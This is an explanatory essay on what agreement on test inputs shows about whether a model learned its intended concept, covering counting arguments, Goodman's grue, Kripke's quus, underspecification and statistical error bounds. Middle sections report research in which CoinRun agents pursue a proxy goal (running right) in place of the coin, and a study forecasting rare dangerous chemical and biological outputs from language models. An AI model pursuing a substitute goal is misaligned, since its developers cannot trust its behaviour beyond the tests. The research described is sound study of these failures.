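# What agreement on test inputs shows about whether a model's internal concepts match the intended ones

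## What it means for a model's concept to match the intended one

People who build artificial intelligence systems usually want the model to learn a particular concept, such as spam for a spam filter or pedestrians for a driving system. They compare the model's answers with the correct ones on a finite set of test inputs, and if the answers agree, they tend to conclude that the model has learned the concept. That conclusion goes beyond the evidence because it covers untested inputs and often includes a claim about what happens inside the model. Agreement on the test supports either of these further claims only when combined with an assumption about what the model could have learned. Most of the disagreement in the field is about which assumption to use and whether it holds.

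### Networks, training and tests

Most current models are neural networks, which turn an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into a list of numbers and pass it through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by stored weights, adds up the products and applies a simple further function. The last layer gives the output. The numbers computed between input and output are called activations. They change with every input, whereas the weights are normally fixed after training. *Towards Integrated Alignment* (Reis and La Cava, 2025) distinguishes behavioural methods for checking models, which use only inputs and outputs, from representational methods, which examine the activations.

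During training, an algorithm runs the network on inputs with known answers and gradually adjusts the weights to reduce the errors. A network with enough weights can store the training answers, so developers hold back some inputs for testing. Success on these inputs shows that the network does more than recall stored answers. But test inputs usually come from the same source as training inputs, such as the same cameras or the same hospital, and any quirk of that source will help the network on both. As Reis and La Cava point out, a model can behave well on the inputs in its training and test sets and badly on others.

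### Three kinds of match

A concept here is a rule that sorts inputs into those that fall under it and those that do not. Two descriptions that sort every possible input the same way describe the same concept. This definition is less demanding than the one most philosophers use. It has the advantage of not requiring a machine to understand anything, since whether AI systems have conceptual understanding is still contested, as *Alignment Games* (2026), a framework for repairing misunderstandings between people and AI systems, acknowledges. The *intended concept* is the rule that the developers mean the model to follow. The *learned concept* is the rule that the model actually follows on all inputs, including untested ones.

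Someone who reports that a model's learned concept matches the intended one may mean any of three things. *Test agreement* means that the two concepts give the same answer on every input in a finite test set. *Full agreement* means that they give the same answer on every possible input. An *internal match* means that part of the model's internal state represents the intended concept and plays that concept's role in producing the output.

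A pocket calculator can give the right answer on every test, or even on every possible input, without adding the way its makers intended. Suppose it takes numbers from 0 to 99 and is meant to add column by column, carrying a one when the units pass nine. A tester tries 12 + 34, 50 + 27 and forty more sums, and every answer is right. If none of those sums needed a carry, the carrying circuit could be broken without the tester noticing, and 18 + 25 would come out as 33. Test agreement therefore does not guarantee full agreement. Now suppose another tester tries all 10,000 pairs and finds no errors. This is full agreement, but the calculator may still not be adding. The manufacturer may have stored 10,000 answers on a memory chip, and nothing on the chip need correspond to the carried one. The answers alone would not distinguish this calculator from one that adds, but an engineer extending both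 to three-digit numbers would notice the difference, because the adder needs another column and the chip needs another 990,000 entries.

An internal match doesn't guarantee full agreement either. A calculator with a perfect adder but a burnt-out bar in the middle of its display will show 0 where it should show 8. An internal match is a stronger claim than full agreement in the sense that it tells us more about how the system works and is harder to establish.

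Real networks have too many possible inputs to list, so a small example is useful. Three yes-or-no attributes (round, red and large) give eight possible objects, which can be pictured as balls and blocks that are red or blue and large or small. If the intended concept is "round", the right answer is yes for the four balls and no for the four blocks. A model that has learned "red" instead will pass a test consisting of a large red ball and a small blue block.

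The case is based on an experiment that the psychologists Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins published in 1961. *A boundedly rational model for category learning* describes six structurally different ways to divide eight such objects into two groups of four. "Round" belongs to the simplest, Type 1, where one attribute determines every answer; the other types require attention to two attributes or all three. *Evaluating Amazon's Mechanical Turk as a Tool for Experimental Behavioral Research*, which repeated the experiment online, notes that people could in theory memorise the eight answers, whatever the grouping. If they did, all six types should be about equally hard. They are not, which psychologists often take as a sign that people look for a rule. Someone who has found the rule and someone who has memorised the list end up giving identical answers, so only the course of their learning hints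 at the difference.

Networks can differ in the same way. One network might have a single unit that is on for balls and off for blocks, and an output that copies that unit. Another might have eight units, one for each object, and an output that comes on whenever any of the four ball units does. Both are right on all eight objects, which is full agreement in this small world. Only the first seems to have a part that stands for roundness, but a critic could add up the four ball units in the second and call the total its "round" state. To answer the critic, we need an account of when an internal state represents something.

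### When an internal state represents something

Two conditions for an internal state to represent something recur in the literature. The state must carry information about the thing, meaning its value depends statistically on whether the thing is there, and the system must use the state. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) adds an intermediate condition, giving three levels. At the first, any state that carries information about a thing represents it, so a person's heart rate represents their excitement. The second level also requires that the information bear on the system's goals, be in a format the rest of the system could read, or both. As an example of the format requirement, signals leaving the retina contain the information needed to identify an object, but only a very complex decoder could extract it, whereas later visual areas hold it in a form that a simple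 weighted sum can pick up. At the third level, the state must actually affect what happens downstream.

A third toy network shows why the last step matters. It has a "round" unit like the first network's, but it computes its output from only the eight object units. The "round" unit carries the information perfectly and in the most convenient format, yet removing it changes no answers. A probe, which is a small classifier trained to read a concept from activations, would still find it easily. Baker and colleagues report that experimenters have found the same thing in brains, where some of the information that can be decoded from neural activity has no causal effect.

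In the eight-unit network, the total of the ball units drives the output, so it technically meets the third level. But so would the last stage of any correct model, which carries the correct answer because the output comes from it. A claim of internal match is informative only if it identifies a part of the model before the output and specifies what that part is supposed to do.

Disciplines differ on whether a representation must only carry information about something or must also be used. Computer scientists require the least. They commonly call any layer's activity a representation of the input, whether or not the network uses it later, although those who take trained networks apart increasingly want evidence of use. Many philosophers reserve the word for states that guide behaviour rather than merely correlate with something. Neuroscientists' standards span the whole range. Some report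 that a cell's firing tracks a stimulus, while others insist that manipulating the activity must change what the animal perceives, as experimenters have shown for a region of the monkey's brain that tracks visual motion. At a neuroscience conference in 2024, Baker and colleagues asked visitors to their poster to mark with stickers the level at which they think about representations and the level at which they publish. Nobody marked a higher level for publishing than for thinking. The poll was small and informal, but the result is what one would expect if researchers want evidence of use and often have to settle for evidence of information.

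Even when both conditions hold, it can be unclear which concept an internal state represents. A region of the frog's brain responds to small dark moving spots and controls the snap at prey, so the information is there and the frog uses it. Researchers have known this for decades but still disagree about whether the state represents "frog food" or "small moving object". In an ordinary pond, the two concepts rarely pick out different things, so interpreting an internal state can run into the same problem as interpreting behavior on a limited set of inputs. Frogs reportedly also snap at cardboard cut-outs that have the shape and movement of a worm. This suggests that the frog relies on features that the worm and the cardboard share, but it doesn't settle whether the frog has a crude concept or is mistaking the cardboard for food.

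### The case for aligning concepts

*Concept Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) makes the most direct argument for why developers should want a model's concepts to match the intended ones, even if its answers are right. The paper contends that value alignment, the project of getting AI systems to share human values, requires matching concepts first, because people state their values in terms of concepts. In one of its examples, a young child believes that a tall thin glass holds more juice than a short wide one, even after watching someone pour the same amount into both. The child and an adult may both want fair shares but still disagree about whether the juice is divided fairly, because the child lacks the concept of volume. Another example is the self-driving Uber that killed a pedestrian who was crossing the road away from a crosswalk. According to the paper, the system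 had no concept of someone crossing there.

Rane and colleagues also observe that a popular way of training models on human preferences targets behaviour. People rank the model's outputs, and the training rewards the kind they prefer. It is unknown how this affects the model's concepts, or whether it encourages human-like ones.

An earlier paper gives the argument a mathematical form. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, consider a machine that watches a person act and tries to infer what the person values. The standard method looks for the rewards R that best explain the behaviour B:

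P(R | B) ∝ P(B | R) · P(R)

To compute P(B | R) it assumes that the person plans with an accurate picture of the world. Now imagine Alice, who would much rather have coffee at the bakery than at the fast-food place. The bakery stands in a courtyard that one can reach only through an unlocked building, and Alice thinks the building is locked. She goes to the fast-food place, and the machine concludes that she prefers it. The remedy is to infer her rewards and her picture of the world, C, together:

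P(R, C | B) ∝ P(B | R, C) · P(R, C)

The paper also bounds the performance lost by skipping this. The two methods differ in performance by at most γ · Rmax / (1 − γ)² times the largest mismatch between the real world and the person's picture of it, where Rmax is the largest reward and γ, between 0 and 1, measures how much future rewards count. The factor multiplying Rmax and the mismatch is 90 at γ = 0.9 and 9,900 at γ = 0.99.

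A bound of this kind limits how large the gap can be but doesn't give its actual size, so the paper also simulates Alice's predicament in three small grid mazes. In the hard condition, the simulated walker preferred a pink goal but could reach it in only one maze, because she did not realise that she could walk through certain squares. The standard method wrongly inferred, with high confidence, that she preferred the yellow goal, while the joint method correctly inferred that she preferred the pink one. A hundred human participants who watched the same routes also took account of what the walker knew, and their judgements of her preferences were much closer to the joint method's than to the standard method's.

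This is good evidence that a mistake about concepts can turn into a mistake about values, but whether it supports the full thesis is less clear. The simulation varied Alice's picture of the maze in only one respect, whether she knew about the passable squares, and a real observer would not have such a short list of possible differences to consider. The successful machine also kept its own accurate map and inferred that Alice's was different. The result therefore supports building a machine that represents which concepts people use, which is a more modest requirement than building one that uses those concepts itself.

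### The case for judging behaviour alone

Others think this attention to a model's internals is misplaced. In medicine, this position is called the "Validation View", which *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* contrasts with the "Explanation View". It holds that the more accurate and reliable a tool proves in clinical validation, the less anyone needs an explanation of how it works. *Putting explainable AI in context* quotes the philosopher Alex John London in defence of this view. London argues that doctors' causal knowledge is often fragmentary, and that when it is, carefully testing whether an intervention works matters more than explaining why. Critics reply that it is dangerous to rely on a system that has only learned correlations.

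The philosophical version of the view is reliabilism, which holds that a belief is justified if the process that produced it usually yields true beliefs. *Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) applies this to algorithms. On this account, a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if and only if the algorithm is reliable, and nobody has to trace how it reached that output. If that is right, a user doesn't need an internal match.

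The user still needs more than test agreement, because for Durán reliability is a propensity and not merely a track record. In his example, the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a network in 2016 on more than 1,850 identity photographs to separate criminals from non-criminals, and reported about 95 per cent accuracy. When they assigned the labels at random and retrained the network, accuracy fell to 48 per cent, so they concluded that the original network was not just fitting noise. Durán denies that any of this justifies believing that a person is a criminal because of their face. The network may have found a real regularity in those photographs, but its accuracy cannot show that the regularity was criminality. He wants reliability to rest also on sound scientific practice and scrutiny by a competent community, just as our trust in microscopes rests partly on the laws of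 optics.

More recently, *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) counts a process as reliable when it usually gives adequate results across the kinds of cases in which people use it. This standard is weaker than full agreement, since it tolerates some errors and ignores inputs that will never come up. But it covers future cases, which the test does not. The reliabilist therefore also needs a premise, perhaps that the cases in use will resemble the tested ones, or that the model could not have learned a rule that departs from the intended one in cases that matter.

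AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), a commentary that opposes trying to explain networks neuron by neuron, warns that any explanation short enough for people to grasp will leave out the edge cases, where risks often arise. It also calls the idea that networks reason by steps people could follow an assumption. If that assumption is false, there may be no internal match to find. The commentary still recommends looking beyond behaviour, by checking and adjusting patterns of activity across many neurons. Good average performance can hide edge cases too. A driving system that recognises pedestrians only at crosswalks will be right nearly all the time, but will miss people elsewhere.

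## Why finitely many right answers leave many concepts open

A rule that recognises pedestrians only at crosswalks passes every test in which people use the crosswalks, and so do many other rules. In the small world of balls and blocks, we can count the rules that pass.

### Counting the survivors

A concept assigns a yes or a no to each of the eight objects, so there are 2^8 = 256 possible concepts. Suppose the intended concept is "round" and a tester shows the model five objects: the two large balls, the two large blocks and the small red block. The model answers yes for the balls and no for the blocks, which rules out every concept that differs on any of the five. The two small balls and the small blue block remain untested. There are 2^3 = 8 ways to assign yes or no to these three, so eight concepts still fit the model's answers. One is "round". Another is "large ball", which assigns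 no to all three. A third is "anything except the blocks in the test", which assigns yes to all three.

With N possible inputs and m different tested ones, the number of survivors is

2^N / 2^m = 2^(N − m)

Each new test halves the number of yes-or-no concepts that fit the answers so far, but the starting number is usually enormous. There are 2^100 possible black-and-white pictures of 10 by 10 pixels, or about 1.3 × 10^30. A concept can include or exclude each picture, so there are 2^(2^100) possible concepts. A million tests would lower the exponent from 2^100 to 2^100 minus a million, a change of less than one part in 10^24.

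The eight surviving concepts also split evenly on every untested object. For example, four give yes for the small blue ball and four give no. A survivor picked at random would, on average, be wrong on half of the untested objects. So if all 256 concepts were equally likely at the start, five right answers would give no information about the other three objects.

The argument doesn't assume much. It requires that some inputs were not tested, which is true of nearly everything except systems small enough to check in full, such as a small calculator. It also requires that a right answer rule out only the concepts that would have given a wrong one on that input, which is hard to deny. It is easier to deny that the model could have learned any of the 256 concepts, and limiting the candidates does lower the count. A network has a fixed number of weights, so it can't compute every function on a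 large set of inputs. But a network with enough weights to store its training answers can also compute many strange functions, so this limit alone won't reduce the count to one. The stronger conclusion, that the test gives no information about other inputs, also requires the remaining concepts to be equally likely. Most people who reject the argument dispute that assumption.

### Grue

Many of the surviving concepts look contrived, but the American philosopher Nelson Goodman showed in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955) that ruling them out for that reason is harder than it seems. He called a thing *grue* if someone examines it before a certain time t and it is green, or if nobody examines it before t and it is blue. No emerald has to change colour to be grue. Let t be the start of next year. Every emerald that anyone has examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. These observations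 fit both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", but the two statements imply different colours for the emeralds that miners dig up next year.

The count already implied that green has rivals like this. Goodman adds that grue's odd form doesn't disqualify it. Grue seems odd because its definition mentions a time, but if we start from grue and its mirror image *bleen*, green is the word whose definition needs a time. Bleen covers things that are blue if someone examines them before t and green otherwise. A thing is then green if someone examines it before t and it is grue, or if nobody does and it is bleen.

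The same difficulty arises with networks. Call an object *bloll* if it is a large ball or a small block, so that large objects are bloll when they are round and small objects are bloll when they are not. Suppose a network receives three numbers for each object. If they stand for round, red and large, the network can compute "round" by copying one number, but it has to combine two to compute "bloll". If they stand for bloll, red and large, it can copy "bloll" but has to combine two numbers to compute "round". Which concept is simpler therefore depends on how the input is coded. Developers who give a network pixels or fragments of words are not using a code that represents their own concepts directly.

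Goodman (1984) held that a valid induction needs "right categorization" as well as the right formal relations between its sentences, so an induction that uses the wrong categories is invalid even if its conclusion happens to be true. He thought green was a right category because people have a long record of predicting with it, and none of predicting with grue. That record may give people a good reason to expect green emeralds. But to apply the same reason to a network, we have to assume that the network sorts things by human categories, which is what the test was supposed to check.

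### Quus

Saul Kripke, in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), raised a related puzzle about following a rule. Imagine a woman who has only ever added numbers below 57. She now works out 68 + 57 and gets 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant a different function, *quus*:

x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57
x quus y = 5, otherwise

All her past sums fit quus as well as plus. She will say that she is applying the same function as before, but Sider's *Kripke on Wittgenstein* quotes Kripke asking, "who is to say what function this was?" On the two-digit calculator, plus and quus agree on 3,249 of the 10,000 pairs, so a tester who kept to small numbers could try all of them without finding a difference.

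The colour of an emerald dug up next year will show whether the green or the grue prediction was right. Kripke's quus example raises the different question of which rule the woman was following all along. Her answer of 125 doesn't settle this, because the sceptic can reply that she meant quus until today. The sceptic also argues that nothing about her past, including what went through her mind, makes it true that she meant plus.

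The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* gives three objections to the obvious reply that she would have answered 125 if asked earlier. First, people have only finitely many dispositions, and some numbers are too long for anyone to add in a lifetime. Second, people make systematic errors. If what people would answer determined what they meant, someone who always forgets to carry would mean some other function and never make a mistake. Third, what someone would answer is not the same as what they ought to answer.

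The reply works better for a trained network. Its learned concept is just the rule its answers follow, and anyone can run it on 68 and 57 and see what it outputs. But the difficulty about errors remains. Judged by its outputs alone, the calculator with the broken carrying circuit perfectly follows a rule other than addition. To call it a faulty adder, we must appeal to something besides its answers, such as what its makers wanted or how its circuits work.

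### Whether simplicity breaks the tie

The main objection to the counting argument is that nobody should treat the eight survivors as equals. "Round" is a simple, natural concept, the objection runs, and training is much more likely to produce it than "anything except the blocks in the test". Probability theory shows what this reply can achieve. Write P(c) for how likely the model was to learn concept c before anyone saw its answers. If c passes the test, its probability afterwards is

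P(c | pass) = P(c) / (sum of P(c′) over all concepts c′ that pass)

The test rules out the concepts that fail but doesn't change the relative odds of those that remain. If the eight remaining concepts were equally likely at the start, "round" ends up with a probability of one in eight. If "round" was a hundred times as likely as each of the other seven, its probability is 100/107, or about 93 per cent. The model gave the same five answers in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the assumption about training.

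Training probably favours some concepts over others. If it picked evenly among everything that fits the training answers, networks would do no better than chance on inputs held back from training, and they usually do much better. One explanation is that far more settings of the weights produce simple functions than complicated ones, so a search that starts from random weights tends to find a simple one. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) cites work by Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis for this kind of bias.

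In the toy world, a strong enough bias solves the problem. Suppose we know that the model has learned a rule about a single attribute, such as "round", "red" or "not large". Any two of the six such rules agree on at most four of the eight objects, so testing any five objects rules out all but one rule. Four may not be enough. If the tester shows only the two red balls and the two blue blocks, "round" and "red" both fit the answers, and neither is simpler than the other.

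A worse problem arises when the intended concept isn't the simplest one that fits. Suppose the developers want a model that picks out balls too big for a toddler to swallow, so the intended concept is "large ball". They test it on the same five objects as before. "Large ball" and "round" both pass, but "round" is simpler, so a model biased towards simplicity will approve the two small balls. A stronger bias makes this mistake more certain. Even if training favours simple concepts, then, the developers still need to know that the intended concept is the simplest of those that pass, by the network's measure of simplicity, which may differ from theirs. That is a lot to assume for a concept like "pedestrian", which has to cover people pushing bicycles and children in animal costumes.

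### How training broke the tie

The best-known case of training that produced the wrong concept comes from the video game CoinRun, in which a character starts at the left end of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained agents, networks that choose the character's moves from the pixels on the screen, on 100,000 automatically generated levels. The agents received a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and no other reward. In every training level the coin lay at the right-hand end, next to a wall, so getting the coin and getting to the right-hand end required the same moves. When the researchers moved the coins to random places, the agents still dodged the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end.

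The 100,000 levels did not distinguish the coin from the right-hand end. If two concepts agree on a whole kind of input, no number of tests of that kind will tell them apart. The agents might also have learned to head for the wall, so Langosco and colleagues built levels with a wall that the character could walk through. In all 114 cases in which the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right. But the same training run had produced a different substitute for the coin in the agent's critic, the part that estimates how much reward is still to come. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference to it.

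Success rates alone can hide this, because an agent that ignores the coin will still often run into it. The 2023 paper *CoinRun* repeated the experiment and found that the standard agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of levels, compared with 55.50 per cent for a baseline agent. According to the paper, the trained agent's small advantage may come only from being better at avoiding monsters and lava and at not getting stuck.

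Small changes to the training levels were enough to change the outcome. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2 per cent of the training levels, the agents went for it much more often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), by Rohin Shah and colleagues, reports that spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of the training levels was enough for an agent to find coins anywhere. But in a maze game where the reward was a piece of cheese in the top right corner, Langosco and colleagues found that the agent kept using location as a guide even after they began to vary the cheese's position. It stopped only when the cheese could appear in quite a large region. The bias towards a substitute can therefore survive some contrary evidence during training.

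It is less certain than people often assume that the agents learned these substitutes because they were simpler. Langosco and colleagues expect substitutes to be easier to learn, either because they use simpler features or because they occur more often than the real goal. They write that running right "appears to be easier" for the agent, but the main evidence for this is that the agents learned to do it. To use simplicity to predict what a network will learn, we need a measure of simplicity that doesn't depend on the result.

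In CoinRun, the agents went wrong in the same way whichever random numbers the training started from. In other cases, the outcome depends on the random numbers. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained 100 copies of the language model BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The runs differed only in the starting weights of the final layer and the order of the training examples. On ordinary test sentences, all 100 scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent, and any two runs gave the same answer on an average of 93.1 per cent of the examples.

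The researchers also used sentences designed to catch models that take a shortcut by assuming that a sentence implies any other sentence made up of its words. "The doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "The lawyer visited the doctor", but a model that takes the shortcut will answer that it does. On examples with subject and object swapped like this, the runs scored from 0 to 66.2 per cent. McCoy and colleagues think that training could have ended at any of many solutions, and that its bias was too weak to favour one of them. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes later work which found that the runs that relied on the shortcut and the runs that did better lie in separate basins, which roughly means that gradually changing the weights from one group's settings to the other's passes through settings that make more errors.

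The BERT result is limited because no run matched the intended concept even on the ordinary examples. Each run got about one in six of them wrong, and the runs disagreed with each other on about 7 per cent. Guessing would have scored 50 per cent on the swapped sentences, so even the best run was far from the intended concept. The experiment does show that two models can be nearly indistinguishable on the usual test and still follow very different rules elsewhere.

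D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) named the general problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training procedure is *underspecified* if it could return many different models that do about equally well on held-back inputs from the same source as the training data. A model that follows the intended concept would score as well as the others, but nothing in the procedure ensures that training returns it. The problem is different when the data themselves favor an unintended concept. In one medical example, doctors had drawn ink marks around the skin lesions they thought were cancerous. The best possible model for those photographs would use the ink, which would be missing when the model had to make the diagnosis itself.

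The paper's simplest example is a standard model of an epidemic. The model has two unknowns: β, the number of people an infected person infects per day at the start, and D, the average number of days that an infection lasts. Early in an epidemic, cases grow at the rate β − 1/D, and the early data determine only that difference. If β is 0.4 and D is 5, the rate is 0.2 a day, and about 15 per cent of the population will be infectious at the peak. If β is 0.3 and D is 10, the rate is also 0.2 a day, but about 30 per cent will be infectious at the peak. Both forecasts come from the same equations with the same number of unknowns, so a preference for simplicity would not help to choose between them.

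D'Amour and colleagues found the same thing in larger systems. They trained a common image-recognition network 50 times, changing only the random numbers used in training. Across the 50 networks, accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points on ordinary test images and 2.4 points on heavily pixelated versions of them. They also trained ten networks to detect diabetic eye disease, and the networks' accuracy varied more on photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test. A hundred language models that rated the similarity of sentences did about equally well on the ordinary test. But the models differed in how closely their associations between professions and gender tracked the actual share of women in those professions, with correlations from 0.3 to 0.7.

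Training a model several times and comparing the results is therefore a useful check, but it reveals an ambiguity between concepts only when random differences between runs lead the models to learn different ones. CoinRun agents would pass this check because they all made the same mistake.

All these systems are old and small by current standards, and a model trained on far more text may well handle the doctor and lawyer example. But size alone doesn't answer the counting argument, because a larger network can compute more functions. D'Amour and colleagues also tested a larger image model that had first trained on a much bigger collection of pictures. It was more accurate, but when they repeated the last stage of its training 30 times, its accuracy had a standard deviation of 1.9 points on images with altered contrast and 0.1 points on ordinary images.

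### Stand-ins for concepts

These models do seem to have learned something, and the philosopher of science Florian Boge offers a way to describe it. In *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem* (2024), he says that a network has a *functional concept proxy* if something in it plays the same causal role as a concept would in human thinking on a certain set of tasks, but fails to do so on some task outside that set. He compares the proxy to a colleague who stands in for you when a decision is due but doesn't take over the rest of your job.

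The definition refers to a set of tasks, which makes clear how little passing a test establishes. A model with the real concept would pass, and so would a model with a proxy that works on tasks like those in the test. Telling them apart requires looking at tasks outside the set. Boge suggests looking for missing connections. Someone who has the concept of a dog can use the fact that dogs have legs and fur to solve a new kind of problem, while a network that labels dogs correctly may be unable to. He is reluctant to say that present networks have concepts, partly because there is little evidence that they are conscious, though a concept in the sense of a sorting rule doesn't require consciousness.

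Boge uses "proxy" broadly. He thinks an automatic door with an electric eye presumably has a proxy for "person", because its designers built one in. Networks are special, in his view, because they develop proxies themselves. This is also why their developers have the problem and the door's makers, who know what sets off the electric eye, do not.

Boge also describes a case in which departing from the intended concept isn't a failure. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to unintentional cues from the people around him, and researchers use his name for networks that succeed by relying on accidental features of their data. Boge's "Actually Smart Hans" is a network that relies on a feature which people have no concept for but which remains reliable on new data. For instance, a network might find a reliable sign of disease that no doctor knows about. Its learned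 concept would then differ from the one its developers intended and serve their purpose better. An input on which the two concepts give different answers shows that they differ, but deciding which one to keep takes other evidence.

### Inputs on which the intended concept is unsettled

So far the intended concept has served as a fixed standard, with a right answer for every input. Kripke's sceptic would dispute that too. The developers have labelled finitely many examples and had finitely many thoughts about them, and the sceptic would ask what makes it true that they meant plus. *Kripkenstein on meaning*, a short PhilPapers guide to the debate, raises the same puzzle for the word "table". Kripke's rival meaning is "tabair", which applies to tables anywhere except at the base of the Eiffel Tower, and to chairs there. Someone who has never talked about furniture at the Eiffel Tower has used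 "table" in a way that fits both meanings.

Philosophers still disagree about how to answer the sceptic, but a developer can reasonably set him aside, as Boge does when he assumes that people really do have concepts. Asking whether a model's concept matches the intended one already assumes that the sceptic is wrong, because if nothing settles what the developers meant, there is no intended concept for the model to match.

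A less radical problem, with more practical consequences, is that our definitions of everyday things never cover every case that might come up. Friedrich Waismann, a philosopher who had worked with Wittgenstein, called this *open texture* in the 1940s. It differs from vagueness. "Round" is vague because we already hesitate over slightly squashed balls. It also has open texture, because someone might one day make a ball that turns into a cube when it gets warm, and our present use of the word doesn't settle whether to call that ball round. "Pedestrian" is a more ordinary example, since most people have never had to decide whether it includes a person on a motorised skateboard.

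Open texture changes the count a little. Suppose the intended concept gives a definite answer on only K of the N inputs, and the m tests are all among those K. The developers can't complain about what a model does on the other N − K, so 2^(N − K) of the surviving concepts match everything they meant. As a share of all survivors, that is

2^(N − K) / 2^(N − m) = 1 / 2^(K − m)

In the toy case, if the developers had no view about the small blue block, K would be 7, and two of the eight surviving concepts would match what the developers intended, instead of one. With thousands of settled but untested inputs, the share of surviving concepts that match is still tiny.

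It also affects how to read a surprising answer. In another of the maze experiments, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line and then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials. They call this a misgeneralised goal only if the agent was meant to collect lines rather than gems. The training levels did not show whether colour or shape mattered. If the researchers had no view either, the gem was not a wrong answer. They would still have to decide what they wanted, and if they based that decision on the agent's choice, its agreement with them on that maze would be no evidence that its concept matched theirs.

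## What a random test sample guarantees

The counting argument applies to any set of test inputs, however the tester chose them. A tester who samples the inputs at random can also draw conclusions about how often the learned and intended concepts differ, without assuming anything about which concepts the model could have learned. These conclusions don't identify which concept the model learned.

### From clean tests to an error rate

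Let p be the probability that a randomly drawn input is a diverging input, meaning one on which the two concepts give different answers. One test comes out clean with probability 1 − p, and n independent tests all come out clean with probability (1 − p)^n. To find the largest p that a clean result leaves reasonably plausible, statisticians usually set this probability to 5 per cent and solve for p:

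(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. After 3,000 clean tests, p is below 0.1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. This means that if p were 0.1 per cent or more, the chance of 3,000 clean tests in a row would be at most 5 per cent. The probability that p is below 0.1 per cent need not be 95 per cent, because it also depends on how likely the various values of p were before the test.

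A rate of 0.1 per cent still allows a million disagreements in a billion uses. Lowering the limit to one in a billion would take three billion tests with no disagreements.

When some answers are wrong, a different formula applies. Let p̂ be the share of the n tests that show a disagreement. The statistician Wassily Hoeffding proved in 1963 that for any margin ε,

P(p ≥ p̂ + ε) ≤ exp(−2nε²)

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 gives a margin of about 1.22/√n. If 60 answers out of 3,000 are wrong, p̂ is 2 per cent and the margin is 2.2 percentage points, so p is below 4.2 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. Halving the margin takes four times as many tests. If none of the 3,000 answers is wrong, Hoeffding's formula gives an upper limit of 2.2 per cent for p, much looser than 0.1 per cent, because the formula must also hold for error rates near one half, where samples vary most.

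### What a low error rate leaves open

When there are few possible inputs, a low enough limit on the error rate shows that the model's concept agrees with the intended one on all of them. Suppose a tester draws from the eight balls and blocks, each equally likely every time. Any concept other than "round" differs from it on at least one object, so p is either zero or at least 1/8. Twenty-three draws without a disagreement rule out a p of 1/8 or more with 95 per cent confidence, so the tester can conclude with the same confidence that the concept matches "round" on all eight objects. With N equally likely inputs, this takes about 3N draws. For black-and-white pictures of 10 by 10 pixels, that is about 4 × 10^30 draws, so the method is practical only when the tester could have tried every input instead.

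In larger worlds, many concepts have a low error rate, and the bound doesn't distinguish between them. In the example of the toy for toddlers, if only one object in 10,000 on the production line is a small ball, a model that has learned "round" instead of "large ball" has an error rate of 0.01 per cent. It has a 74 per cent chance of passing 3,000 random tests. If it passes, the conclusion that its error rate is below 0.1 per cent will be true, but the model will still be wrong about every small ball. The bound limits how often the answers differ, but not which inputs they differ on or how much harm those errors do.

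A developer who worries about rare but disastrous answers therefore needs more than a random test sample. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, note that test sets usually contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed language models process billions a day. This difference in scale alone can lead to failures in deployment that testing missed, even if the test queries come from the same distribution as the deployment queries.

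A language model's output is partly random, so the same query can produce a refusal on one run and dangerous instructions on the next. Jones and colleagues get more information from each query by estimating its probability q of producing the unwanted behaviour. They convert q into a score, −ln(−ln q), which rises with q. They then plot the ten highest scores against the logarithm of how rare such scores are, fit a straight line, and extend it to estimate how risky the riskiest queries in a much larger set would be. In experiments on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, they used samples of 900 queries to forecast the risk for 90,000, and 86 per cent of the forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true risk.

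The straight line is an additional assumption. Extreme value theory gives fairly general conditions under which it should hold, but as Jones and colleagues acknowledge, a sample may be too small to show the shape of the distribution's far end. Their forecasts of the riskiest query were too low 34 per cent of the time, and errors in that direction would give a developer false confidence.

### Draws, inputs in use and labels

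The 3/n limit requires independent draws. Suppose a tester takes 3,000 frames of dashcam video from 30 journeys. If all the frames from a journey give the same result, the tester has in effect run 30 tests, and the limit is about 10 per cent instead of 0.1 per cent. The choice of model must also be independent of the test. If developers try 100 models on the same 3,000 independent inputs and keep one that passes, each bad model had its own chance of passing by luck. Allowing for that raises the limit from 0.1 per cent to about 0.25 per cent.

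The guarantee also requires the inputs in use to follow the test distribution. If they differ, but no input is more than ten times as likely in use as in the test, the error rate in use is at most ten times the rate under the test distribution, so 0.1 per cent becomes at most 1 per cent. No such limit applies if users supply inputs that the test could never have drawn, such as CoinRun levels with the coin moved. Benchmarks written for people don't meet the requirement, because they are not random samples of what users ask a model.

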